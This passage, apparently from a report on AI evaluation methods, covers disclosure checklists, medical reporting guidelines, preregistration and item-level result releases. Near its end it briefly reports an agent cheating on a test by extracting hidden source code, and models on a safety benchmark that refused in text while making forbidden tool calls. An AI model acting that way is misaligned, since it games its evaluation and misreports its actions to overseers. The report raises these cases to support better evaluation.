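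Testing with several scaffolds also makes a ranking of models more trustworthy. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that a ranking would hold fully under new conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841. For *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is

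$$R = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_{MT}}{t} + \dfrac{V_{MS}}{s} + \dfrac{V_E}{ts}}$$

Here $V_M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models. $V_{MT}$ and $V_{MS}$ measure how much better some models do on particular tasks or in particular scaffolds, and $V_E$ is the remaining variation. Adding tasks reduces every error term except $V_{MS}/s$.

In an invented example, $V_M$ and $V_{MT}$ are 1, $V_{MS}$ is 0.5 and $V_E$ is 3.3. With 200 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is 0.66, and even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Running 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds takes the same number of attempts but gives a reliability of 0.78. In their data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would add at most 0.097 to the reliability. Many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of scaffold effects are rough.

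Reporting both kinds of result therefore need not double the cost. A tester can choose fewer tasks and run them first with the same scaffold for every model, then with the strongest scaffold found for each model. The report should give the cost of each score. A buyer can see from the gap between the two scores how much of the performance depends on a particular scaffold, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

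## Filling in a minimum disclosure checklist

Listing everything that can change an agent's score would take many pages, and few readers would know which facts to look for. A disclosure checklist is a fixed list of facts that should accompany a published result. Testers can work through it while writing a report, and readers can use it to find gaps. OpenAI's playbook bases what to disclose on the claim a tester wants to make, whereas a checklist is the same for every report of one type.

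### Four checklists compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed of the current checklists. It is meant for the reports that developers publish with new models, and its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities that someone could misuse. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), concentrates on the circumstances of a test, such as who did it and who paid. *EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), proposes a short summary of all of a model's test results. The similarly named Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in 2026, are the newest and are assembled by software from existing databases.

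| Checklist | Who wrote it | Where the items came from | Structure | What is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and an independent researcher | An earlier checklist, three separate drafts, comments from 23 outside experts | 28 criteria in six groups | A minimum for each criterion, plus further details for full credit |
| Audit Cards | Researchers at five institutions, including MIT and Stanford | 25 papers and interviews with 10 experts | Three principles and six features | All nine parts, though their importance varies with the reader and the type of audit |
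| EvalCards | Researchers at five European universities | 68 papers from 2018 to 2025 | A card with six sections | The card's fields, but no particular test |
| Evaluation Cards | The EvalEval Coalition, a large group of researchers | 52 papers and interviews with practitioners | Five stages, from design to publication | Nothing, since a partly filled card is acceptable |

STREAM's six groups cover the threat behind the test, its construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for answers graded by people and those for answers graded by a model. Normally, no more than 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a single test. The developer's own report has to contain the facts. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives scores for human experts and the developer's report omits them, the report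 fails the criterion covering those scores.

The three checklists that people fill in by hand agree on the test and the method, but on little else:

| Field | STREAM | Audit Cards | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test covers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompting and scoring | Yes, in detail | Yes, with details left to guides for each method | Yes, for each benchmark |
| Evaluator's identity | Only graders and authors of the answer key | Yes, including expertise and background | Only outside risk assessors |
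| Conflicts of interest | No general criterion | Yes, including how the evaluator was chosen and paid | No |
| Access | Model version and active safeguards | Yes, plus time, computing power and funding | No |
| Human baseline | Yes, or a reason for leaving it out | No separate field | No |
| Effect on a decision | Yes, including what would have changed the conclusion | No separate field | No |
| Corrections | No | Contact details and a way to request corrections | A procedure for challenging claims |

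A developer could therefore satisfy all of STREAM without revealing how it chose and paid an outside tester, and an audit card could be complete without any human scores. None of the three checklists has a field for failed runs sorted by cause, though these failures can decide the result of an agent test. A tester who wants to cover all of this has to combine the checklists.

### What published reports leave out

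Testers usually describe what they tested and how, but rarely what access they had or what conflicts of interest they faced. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each part of an audit card. The overall average was 0.86. Scope averaged 1.25 and procedure 1.15, but access averaged 0.35 and integrity, which includes conflicts of interest, 0.15. Only three reports addressed integrity, mostly by describing contracts with the people who supplied the human baseline. No report listed conditions that would make its findings obsolete.

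In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test, and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

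The developers could learn a lot from each other, since 16 of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report. But no report included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The Gemini report was especially hard to interpret because it lacked human scores. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the abilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. One of those comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test.

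Dhar and colleagues used published information to fill in cards for three models. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base has no metric for 6 of 11 benchmarks and no safety results. These gaps are marked "N.A", but so are places where a developer chose a different way of prompting. A checklist needs separate entries for "not applicable" and "not reported", because only the second is a fault.

On a much larger scale, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their databases lacked at least one basic setting needed for replication. When a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields for these settings and the outside parties 16.6%. The original reports may have included some of the settings that are missing from the databases.

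### Disclosed, partial or absent

A field can contain an entry and still tell readers too little. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, wrote rules for such cases after their first attempts at scoring produced disagreements. A disclosed field gets 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and an absent one 0. Their rules include these:

| Field | Partial or absent | Disclosed |
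|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | "We evaluate on SWE-bench Verified" (partial) | The same, with a release tag or commit hash |
| Items used | "We evaluate on the test set" (partial) | "All 500 tasks" |
| Environment | A container label such as "latest" (partial); a description in prose (absent) | An image digest |
| Sampling | "Greedy decoding", meaning temperature 0 (partial) | The same, with the number of attempts per task |
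| Cost | A general remark about computing power (absent) | Tokens, dollars or running time |
| Failures | "The model often misread the screenshot" (absent) | Named causes, with counts and the tasks affected |

A sentence can pass one rule and fail another. For example, "We evaluated on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified" identifies the items the tester used but not their version.

The meaning of "partial" varies between checklists. McCaslin and colleagues award half a point only if a report includes everything in a criterion's minimum. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is an interval with its confidence level, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives the number of runs but no interval gets no points, although a reader might call that partial disclosure.

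Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied their rules to twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP) test single answers. These are the average scores:

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Single-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
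| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers gave an image digest or the cost of running the test. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, the scaffold field, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agents' average, though they suggest that it pulls the average down. Without that field, the average would be 0.36. The largest gap is in cost, where the scoring looks inconsistent. MBPP received full marks for reporting the computing power used in training. SWE-bench's paper also reported training time, but got zero because it omitted the cost of running the test.

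The scores for inference settings are also inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both report greedy decoding and one attempt per task, and both omit the inference engine for open models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 and AgentBench got 1.

The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, relying for two papers on the abstract and the code repository's front page. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor could change two or three individual scores. Changing three scores by half a point would move the agents' average by less than 0.04, but could change a single paper's score a lot. The sample contains only papers that introduced benchmarks, so the audit doesn't measure how well later testers report results on them.

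Reed and colleagues used a more careful procedure, in which two people scored most tests independently and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements, voted on the few that remained, and sent the results to the developers for comment. They still found some subjective judgment unavoidable.

### A complete record with three deletions

The record below describes a test of a model, Larch 2, on a benchmark called RepairYard, all of them invented. It combines fields from STREAM, Audit Cards, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template for agent runs. A real record would give the commit and digest codes in full.

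| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Two engineers at an outside testing firm, each with five years' experience of testing coding agents |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer chose the firm and paid a fixed fee; it could correct facts in the report but not block publication |
| Access | The release version through the API for three weeks; no access to the weights or hidden reasoning |
| Purpose | To find out whether Larch 2 can repair unfamiliar software without help |
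| Benchmark | RepairYard 2.1, commit 7be41d0…, all 120 tasks; one example attached |
| Grader | The tests in the same commit; a repair counts only if every test passes |
| Model | larch-2-2026-07-30, run from 3 to 7 August 2026 with normal safeguards |
| Scaffold | Inspect's ReAct agent, commit c09a52e…; shell and editor; system prompt attached |
| Environment | Container image sha256:9c1e… |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, one attempt per task, no seed available |
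| Limits | 5 million tokens or 4 hours per task |
| Elicitation | 30 hours of work on 20 separate development tasks; eight prompts tried, best one kept |
| Cost | 310 million input tokens and 14 million output tokens; $1,140 at list prices |
| Failures | 54: 30 wrong repairs, 9 over a limit, 3 refusals and 12 crashes from lack of memory; listed by task |
| Reporting rule | Rerun a crashed task once; a second crash counts as a failure |
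| Result | 66 of 120, or 55%; 95% interval 46% to 64% |
| Human baseline | Six professional programmers, hired through an agency, did 20 tasks each with web access but no AI; they solved 84 of 120, or 70% |
| Decision | On 20 July, the developer told the firm that a score of 60% or more would lead to restricted access; it released the model without restrictions on 28 August |
| Disagreement and review | One engineer thought the crash rule too strict; an outside statistician reviewed the draft |
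| Corrections | A contact address, with a reply promised within 14 days |
| Withheld | 119 tasks, to keep them out of training data; a government institute has read them and confirms that the example is typical |

If the firm deleted the failure counts, readers could no longer re-score the result under a different rule. Leaving out the 12 crashes would give 66/108, or 61%, which is above the developer's threshold. Someone who saw only "66 of 120" couldn't tell that the release decision depended on how the firm counted crashes.

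If the firm also deletes the container digest, another team can't replicate the test in the same environment. If that team gets 62%, nobody can tell whether the cause was chance or a newer version of a library in the container.

Without the 20 July threshold, readers who had the other fields could still re-score or replicate the test, but they couldn't tell whether the developer followed a rule it had set in advance or chose one after seeing the score.

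The complete record would score 1.0 on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five fields. The first deletion would lower the score to 0.8 and the second to 0.7. The third would not change it, because none of the five fields covers decisions.

### What a report may withhold

Testers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Published test items can end up in training data, biological test questions may contain dangerous information, and a developer may want to protect its methods from competitors.

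McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a report for such omissions if it both confirms that the developer shared the specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that party about the information. A sentence such as "we omit the details for security reasons" meets neither condition.

Partial disclosure is often possible too. STREAM requires at least one example item with an answer, but lets the developer black out major parts if the rest still shows how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues' own example omits the names of the pathogen and the genes, but still shows that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one item preserves most of the benefit of keeping a benchmark private. Staufer and colleagues suggest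 describing the evaluator's background through anonymous, combined information about the team.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi let a developer disclose a secret prompt's checksum instead of its full text. An investigator who later sees the prompt can use the checksum to confirm that it is the same one. The checksum doesn't help anyone replicate the test in the meantime.

These rules rely heavily on the independent party. STREAM leaves it largely to developers to judge what is too sensitive to publish, and its protection for sensitive details also covers proprietary methods. A developer could label inconvenient details as sensitive, so the institute needs to state what it saw and checked, not just that it "received the documents".

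### Do checklists reward form over substance?

A developer can fill in every field for a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if the tests and the risk assessment are highly flawed, and they say that nobody should use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this.

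Supporters answer that outsiders need these facts to find the flaws. OpenAI's virology test of o3 partly supports this. The o3 report gave 59% for both o3 and an earlier model, o1, and stated that the models had to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which required them to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Because OpenAI had named the format, Reed and colleagues could suggest that the easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models. But the disclosure alone didn't reveal o3's improvement until SecureBio ran a second test.

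Careful wording can make it harder to fill in a checklist with empty answers. McCaslin and colleagues ask for specific facts, such as the question writers' experience and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They avoided questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because almost any sentence would satisfy them. A developer could still lie, and Staufer and colleagues concede that a checklist offers no way to verify what people enter. They note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

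Adding up the fields lets a developer raise its total by completing the easy ones. To counter this, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a scoring scheme for model documentation, gives safety evaluation 25% of the total and critical risk 20%, while implementation and sustainability together get 5%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi weight all fields equally to avoid arguments about importance, and publish the score for each field beside the average. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all the criteria.

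A more practical objection is that filling in a checklist takes work. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms completed by hand duplicate what is already in model cards, and that testers have rarely adopted such forms. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many of their criteria take only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that the harness write most of the record, and provide patches of about 30 lines that do this for two open-source agents. Their checking program catches missing fields and wrong data types but would accept an implausible value, such as a temperature of 999, so a person still has to read the record.

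It isn't yet clear whether checklists improve reporting. Every report that Staufer and colleagues or Reed and colleagues scored came out before the checklist in question, so the results show gaps in reporting but not whether checklists reduce them. Scoring the same developers' later reports would be a better test, particularly if the scorers didn't help write the checklist.

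## Applying reporting guidelines from medicine and other sciences

Medical researchers have used reporting checklists for 30 years, long enough to study their effects. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which appeared in 1996 and covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments at random. Newer medical guidelines cover AI, and researchers in other fields have written their own for studies that use language models.

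### How a medical guideline works

The organisers of a reporting guideline first list candidate items from earlier guidelines and published research. They then run a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item independently and anonymously, often in several rounds with feedback in between. A smaller panel discusses the results and agrees on the final checklist. An accompanying document explains the reason for each item.

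Some guidelines go through this process more thoroughly than others. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* describes the process planned for TRIPOD+AI, which covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It included up to three survey rounds and a 70% agreement threshold. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), which extends TRIPOD+AI to language models, describes only one round. Of the 56 people invited, 26 responded, 14 of them from North America. The consensus meeting began a day before the survey closed. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the faster process may have limited the breadth of input.

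The EQUATOR Network keeps a searchable library of health research guidelines. Its record for TRIPOD-LLM lists the study type, the full reference, related guidelines and the guideline's website.

*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers?* lists three ways journals can endorse a guideline: publishing an editorial in support, mentioning the guideline in their instructions to authors, or requiring a completed checklist with each manuscript. Well over 200 journals had endorsed CONSORT when *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals* appeared, and more than 600 had done so when its successor, *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, appeared.

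### Which guideline fits which AI study

| What the study does | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Assigns patients or doctors at random to work with or without an AI system | CONSORT-AI |
| Sets out the plan for such a trial | SPIRIT-AI |
| Develops or tests a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome | TRIPOD+AI |
| Develops, adapts or tests a language model for a health task | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Compares an AI system's diagnoses with a trusted reference test | STARD-AI |
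| Tries out an AI decision aid in real care at an early stage | DECIDE-AI |
| Tests the health advice that a chatbot gives | CHART |

Which guideline applies depends more on the study than on the system. TRIPOD-LLM applies to a study that gives a chatbot exam questions, and CHART to one that judges the chatbot's advice to patients. CONSORT-AI applies if researchers give a random half of a hospital's doctors access to the same chatbot and compare their diagnoses with the other half's. Some studies fit none of these. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes a planned guideline for interview studies and other qualitative research that uses language models.

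### TRIPOD-LLM applied to a medical question-answering test

The TRIPOD-LLM guideline by Gallifant and colleagues has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Each study needs to report only the items that apply to its design (such as evaluating an existing model) and its task (such as summarising text).

Suppose a hospital team tests Larch 2, the invented model from the disclosure record above, on 400 multiple-choice questions about kidney disease. The table shows the main entries:

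| Item | Subject | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | Intended use and users | A study aid for junior doctors, not for patient care |
| 5a, 5c | Source and dates of the data | Four kidney specialists wrote the questions from March to May 2026; the developer says the training data ends in January 2026 but gives no start date |
| 6a | Model | larch-2-2026-07-30 |
| 6c | Prompt and settings | Full prompt attached; temperature 1.0, at most 8,000 output tokens, no seed |
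| 6d, 6e | From output to answer | A script reads the last letter; six outputs without a letter count as wrong |
| 7c | Outcome and date | Correct answers divided by 400; run on 10 August 2026 |
| 7e | Comparison | Twelve junior doctors answered the same questions without books and averaged 71% |
| 8a–8c | Answer key | Two specialists answered each question separately and agreed on 372; a third settled the other 28 |
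| 9a, 9b | Choice of prompt | Five prompts tried on 50 other questions, best one kept |
| 12 | Computing | $9 at list prices |
| 14a, 14b | Funding and conflicts | Hospital funds; no ties to the developer |
| 14e, 14f | Data and code | Code public; questions available on request |
| 17 | Result | 312 of 400, or 78% |

The dates are particularly useful because they show that the specialists wrote the questions after the training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen them.

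Under TRIPOD-LLM, multiple-choice questions count as classification, so item 7a, on the quality of generated text, doesn't apply. If Larch 2 had written free-text answers, the team would also have had to report measures such as relevance and types of error. Item 7d, which covers the graders' qualifications, instructions and agreement, would then matter a great deal.

TRIPOD-LLM's items on a study protocol and registration (14c and 14d) apply only to studies in healthcare settings, such as a model in use on a hospital ward. Item 17 requires results on "pre-specified metrics", but the hospital team wouldn't have to show when it chose its metric. TRIPOD-LLM also has no separate item for the harness version, the number of runs or a confidence interval, so the team should add all three.

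Gallifant and colleagues stress that the TRIPOD-LLM checklist doesn't measure a study's quality. It can still make a paper easier to check. For example, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* comes with a completed checklist that shows where the paper covers each item.

### Guidelines in other fields

REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues, is for research that uses machine learning to reach scientific conclusions, such as a study that predicts civil wars. The NeurIPS reproducibility checklist covers research on machine learning itself. Authors complete it for each submission and describe the algorithm, the experimental setup and the statistics.

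In software engineering, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, give eight guidelines. Researchers should:

1. declare how they used a language model;
2. report its version and configuration;
3. document the prompts and the surrounding system;
4. report logs of the sessions;
5. choose suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics;
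6. include an open model as a baseline;
7. check the model's outputs against human judgment;
8. discuss limitations and how they dealt with them.

Each guideline separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), and both depend on which of seven types of study the researchers are doing. Baltes and colleagues also specify which facts belong in the paper and which may go in supplementary material. The open baseline is an unusual requirement for a reporting guideline because it changes the experiment. Later researchers can rerun this baseline after a commercial model has changed or disappeared.

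Fields disagree about how much to disclose. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing prompts in full, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. Navarro and colleagues' guidelines for human-computer interaction research require detail only for prompts central to a paper's claims, partly to save time and pages. Every prompt is central to a benchmark score, so the stricter rule fits better.

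Social scientists often use language models to label texts and then analyse the labels statistically. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) argue that a replication of such work should produce the same distribution of results rather than identical outputs. Suppose ten original runs scored between 78% and 82%, with a mean of 80%. Ten new runs with a similar mean and spread would be a successful replication, even if many individual labels had changed.

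A stable result can still be wrong. In tests on three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement method could turn a positive relationship into a negative one in later statistical analysis. They recommend using a standard structure for prompts and releasing code, prompts, labelling instructions, training data and trained models.

### Fixing the plan before the run

Researchers usually fill in a reporting checklist after they know the results. To preregister an evaluation, they write down their hypotheses, metrics, exclusions and analysis before the run, and upload the plan to a repository that timestamps it.

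Preregistration guards against p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Suppose a tester compares two equally good models in 20 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false finding. The probability of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Readers who see only the comparison that "worked" can't tell that there were 19 others.

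Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, built preregistration into a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and the criteria for success.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the full data.
5. Do the planned analysis and investigate anything unexpected.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every deviation from the plan, and file the final report beside the original.

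Testers may keep the plan private or show it only to selected reviewers. They may also depart from it and explore the data freely, as long as they disclose this. Carro and colleagues don't recommend the protocol for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work or routine tests with settled methods. They consider it most valuable when others will rely on the results as evidence, for instance in an audit.

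A preregistered plan exposes some after-the-fact choices but not others:

| Choice | Can readers detect it from the plan? |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of five runs instead of the mean | Yes, if the plan fixes the rule |
| Leaving out crashed tasks | Yes, if the plan says how they count |
| Switching to a more flattering metric | Yes |
| Dropping a planned benchmark | Yes |
| Registering several plans and citing the one that worked | Only if all the plans are public |
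| Never publishing an unwelcome result | Only if the plan is public |
| Trying out the test on the model before registering | No |

The last row is the biggest problem for language models. In a drug trial, researchers register their plan before the data exists, but a tester can often run a whole benchmark on a released model in an afternoon and then "preregister" the analysis. Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that don't fit a study already done. A timestamp alone can't rule it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, lists its deviations from a preregistered plan, which is good practice. But it reports only that the plan was older than the preprint, which doesn't show that the plan came before the data.

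Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models, preregister it with a rule for which future models qualify, and do the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist when they preregister, they can't tune the method to it.

To test the idea, they used two tasks in which any apparent effect had to be false. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories, although nobody had tried to change the participants' diets. The study covered 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared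 on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven false effects disappeared.

Luck may explain much of the diary result. The researchers counted an effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 comparisons. If the answers were coin tosses, 31% of configurations would pass that threshold by chance, and 69% of those would fail on the next model. That is close to the reported 72.7%, so the result is weak evidence that successive models differ in how easily researchers can manipulate them. The protocol is still useful in such cases, because it tests lucky results again on the next model, where they can fail.

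The method suits research that uses a model as a measuring instrument. A tester evaluating a particular model can't substitute its successor, but new test items written after registration would offer similar protection.

Preregistration also doesn't guarantee construct validity, as *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* notes. A tester could follow the plan perfectly and still measure the wrong ability.

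Few AI evaluators seem to preregister. A funding pitch, *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, reports that the preregistration field in Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards was empty for all 635 benchmarks. An empty field doesn't prove that nobody preregistered, and the pitch's author is raising money for a tool to record such commitments. The UK AI Security Institute does preregister, according to Carro and colleagues.

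There is also little evidence yet on PREP-Eval itself. Carro and colleagues illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case. Applying the protocol to finished studies can reveal missing information, but it can't show whether preregistration would have changed what the researchers reported.

### Do guidelines improve reporting?

The best evidence comes from CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, and with the same journals before endorsement. Endorsing journals did better than non-endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but only five differences were statistically significant.

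This is modest support for endorsement. Journals decide whether to endorse CONSORT, so those that do may already have had more careful editors. Endorsement can also mean only that a journal's instructions to authors recommend the checklist. The review therefore doesn't show what would happen if every journal strictly enforced it.

Most studies of reporting in AI papers, like those of datasheets and disclosure checklists, measure only how much information is missing, not whether a guideline helps. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 papers published at three leading conferences from 2022 onward. Of these, 92% named the model but only 16% gave its exact version. About 70% printed the prompts word for word, and 23% discussed prompting as a possible threat to their results. One person extracted the data from most papers,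 after two practice rounds to agree on the rules. Korn and colleagues also surveyed 105 members of the conferences' programme committees, who expected more detail than papers provided, particularly on model versions and the reasons for choosing a prompt.

Medical papers have similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they often omitted details of the prompts and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found that none of eight studies gave its full prompts and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM.

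These gaps affect replication. Baltes and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce software engineering papers from 2024. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and had released code or data, only five were complete enough to run, and none of those five could be fully reproduced. Better reporting would have helped with the other 13, but it might not have helped with these five, because commercial models can change after publication.

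### What doesn't carry over from medicine

Medical guidelines change slowly. CONSORT's main revisions came in 2001, 2010 and 2025, while a language model can be obsolete before a paper about it passes peer review. Gallifant and colleagues therefore made TRIPOD-LLM a living document, whose expert panel meets every three months to consider changes. Authors need to cite the version they used, because "follows TRIPOD-LLM" could otherwise refer to different lists. Frequent revision also makes it harder to study whether a guideline works, since papers from different years may have followed different versions.

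In medicine, a journal can reject a trial report that lacks a reporting checklist, and most countries require researchers to register clinical trials in advance. AI companies publish model reports on their own websites, without an editor who could reject them. Standards for these reports, including McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM, therefore depend largely on companies choosing to follow them.

A customer who commissions an evaluation can partly fill this role. Carro and colleagues suggest that PREP-Eval could serve as a set of requirements in an evaluation contract. The customer could then withhold the final payment until the tester has delivered the original plan, the results and an explanation of every deviation.

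## Releasing answers and logs for each test item

Even a report that follows every guideline is the tester's summary. To check it, or to answer a question the tester didn't think of, readers need the run record of every attempt at every item.

### What a run record holds

| | Question-answering test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full prompt and settings | The task, instructions, tools and starting state of the environment |
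| Model's behaviour | Its output | Every message, command and tool call, in order |
| Environment's response | Usually none | Tool results, changed files, and the state after each step |
| Ending | Finished, refused, cut off or failed | The same, plus the time and tokens used |
| Scoring | Extracted answer, reference answer, item score | Final files or state, grader's output, item score |

An average can hide a lot of information. In an invented example, models A and B each answer ten questions about drug doses, and both score 60%.

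| Items | Patient | A | B | Detail in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | Adult | Right | Right | – |
| 3, 4 | Adult | Right | Wrong | B's output is empty because the request timed out |
| 6 | Child | Right | Right | – |
| 7, 8 | Child | Wrong | Right | A gave the adult dose |
| 9 | Child | Wrong | Wrong | The models gave different wrong answers |
| 10 | Child | Wrong | Wrong | Both answered 12 mg, but the answer key has 1.2 mg, a typing error |

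Correcting the answer key for item 10 raises both scores to 70% without a new run. B never gave a wrong adult dose, so rerunning items 3 and 4 could raise its score to 90%. A's three remaining errors are real and all concern children. A children's hospital would have reason to look further at B, though ten items are far too few to choose between A and B.

Item results also make comparisons between models more precise. Suppose model C solves 140 of 200 items and model D solves 128, a gap of 6 points. With only the totals, a reader has to treat the results as two unrelated samples, and the standard error of the gap is 4.7 points. But both models attempted the same items, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagreed. If only C solved *b* of the *n* items and only D solved *c*, the standard error is

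$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* = 20 and *c* = 8, the standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% interval is about 1 to 11 points, so C is probably better. With *b* = 50 and *c* = 38, the totals are the same, but the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval includes zero.

Results from many models can help find broken items. If strong models fail an item that weaker models pass, the answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses item-level data to identify low-quality items. It also introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

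An agent's cheating may be visible only in its commands. For example, a final answer wouldn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code. Masters and colleagues found a related problem in the public records of GAP, a safety benchmark for agents that use tools. Of 4,855 responses whose text counted as safe, 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those cases, the model had refused the request in its text.

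### The case for item-level reporting

In the *Science* policy article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that averages make it hard to predict where a system will fail. One system that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, yet missed some cancers that all six had found.

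Burnell and colleagues asked researchers to break down scores by features that might affect performance. They also asked them to publish every recorded result for every item, along with the items' labels so that others could study different subgroups. They warned that small subgroups can produce chance findings, and advised researchers to choose important features in advance where possible and to correct for multiple comparisons.

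The article cites a 2018 analysis which estimated that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. That estimate is too old to show how common the practice is now. Burnell and colleagues wrote that researchers had little incentive to clean and maintain such data, and that many feared others would find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up work first. They suggested that conferences and funders require researchers to release the data, and that researchers get credit when others reuse their results.

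These measures have less influence on companies. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the article, acknowledged in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that changing publication practices isn't enough when so much AI development happens in industry.

Some testers do publish detailed records:

| Source | Public for each item | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
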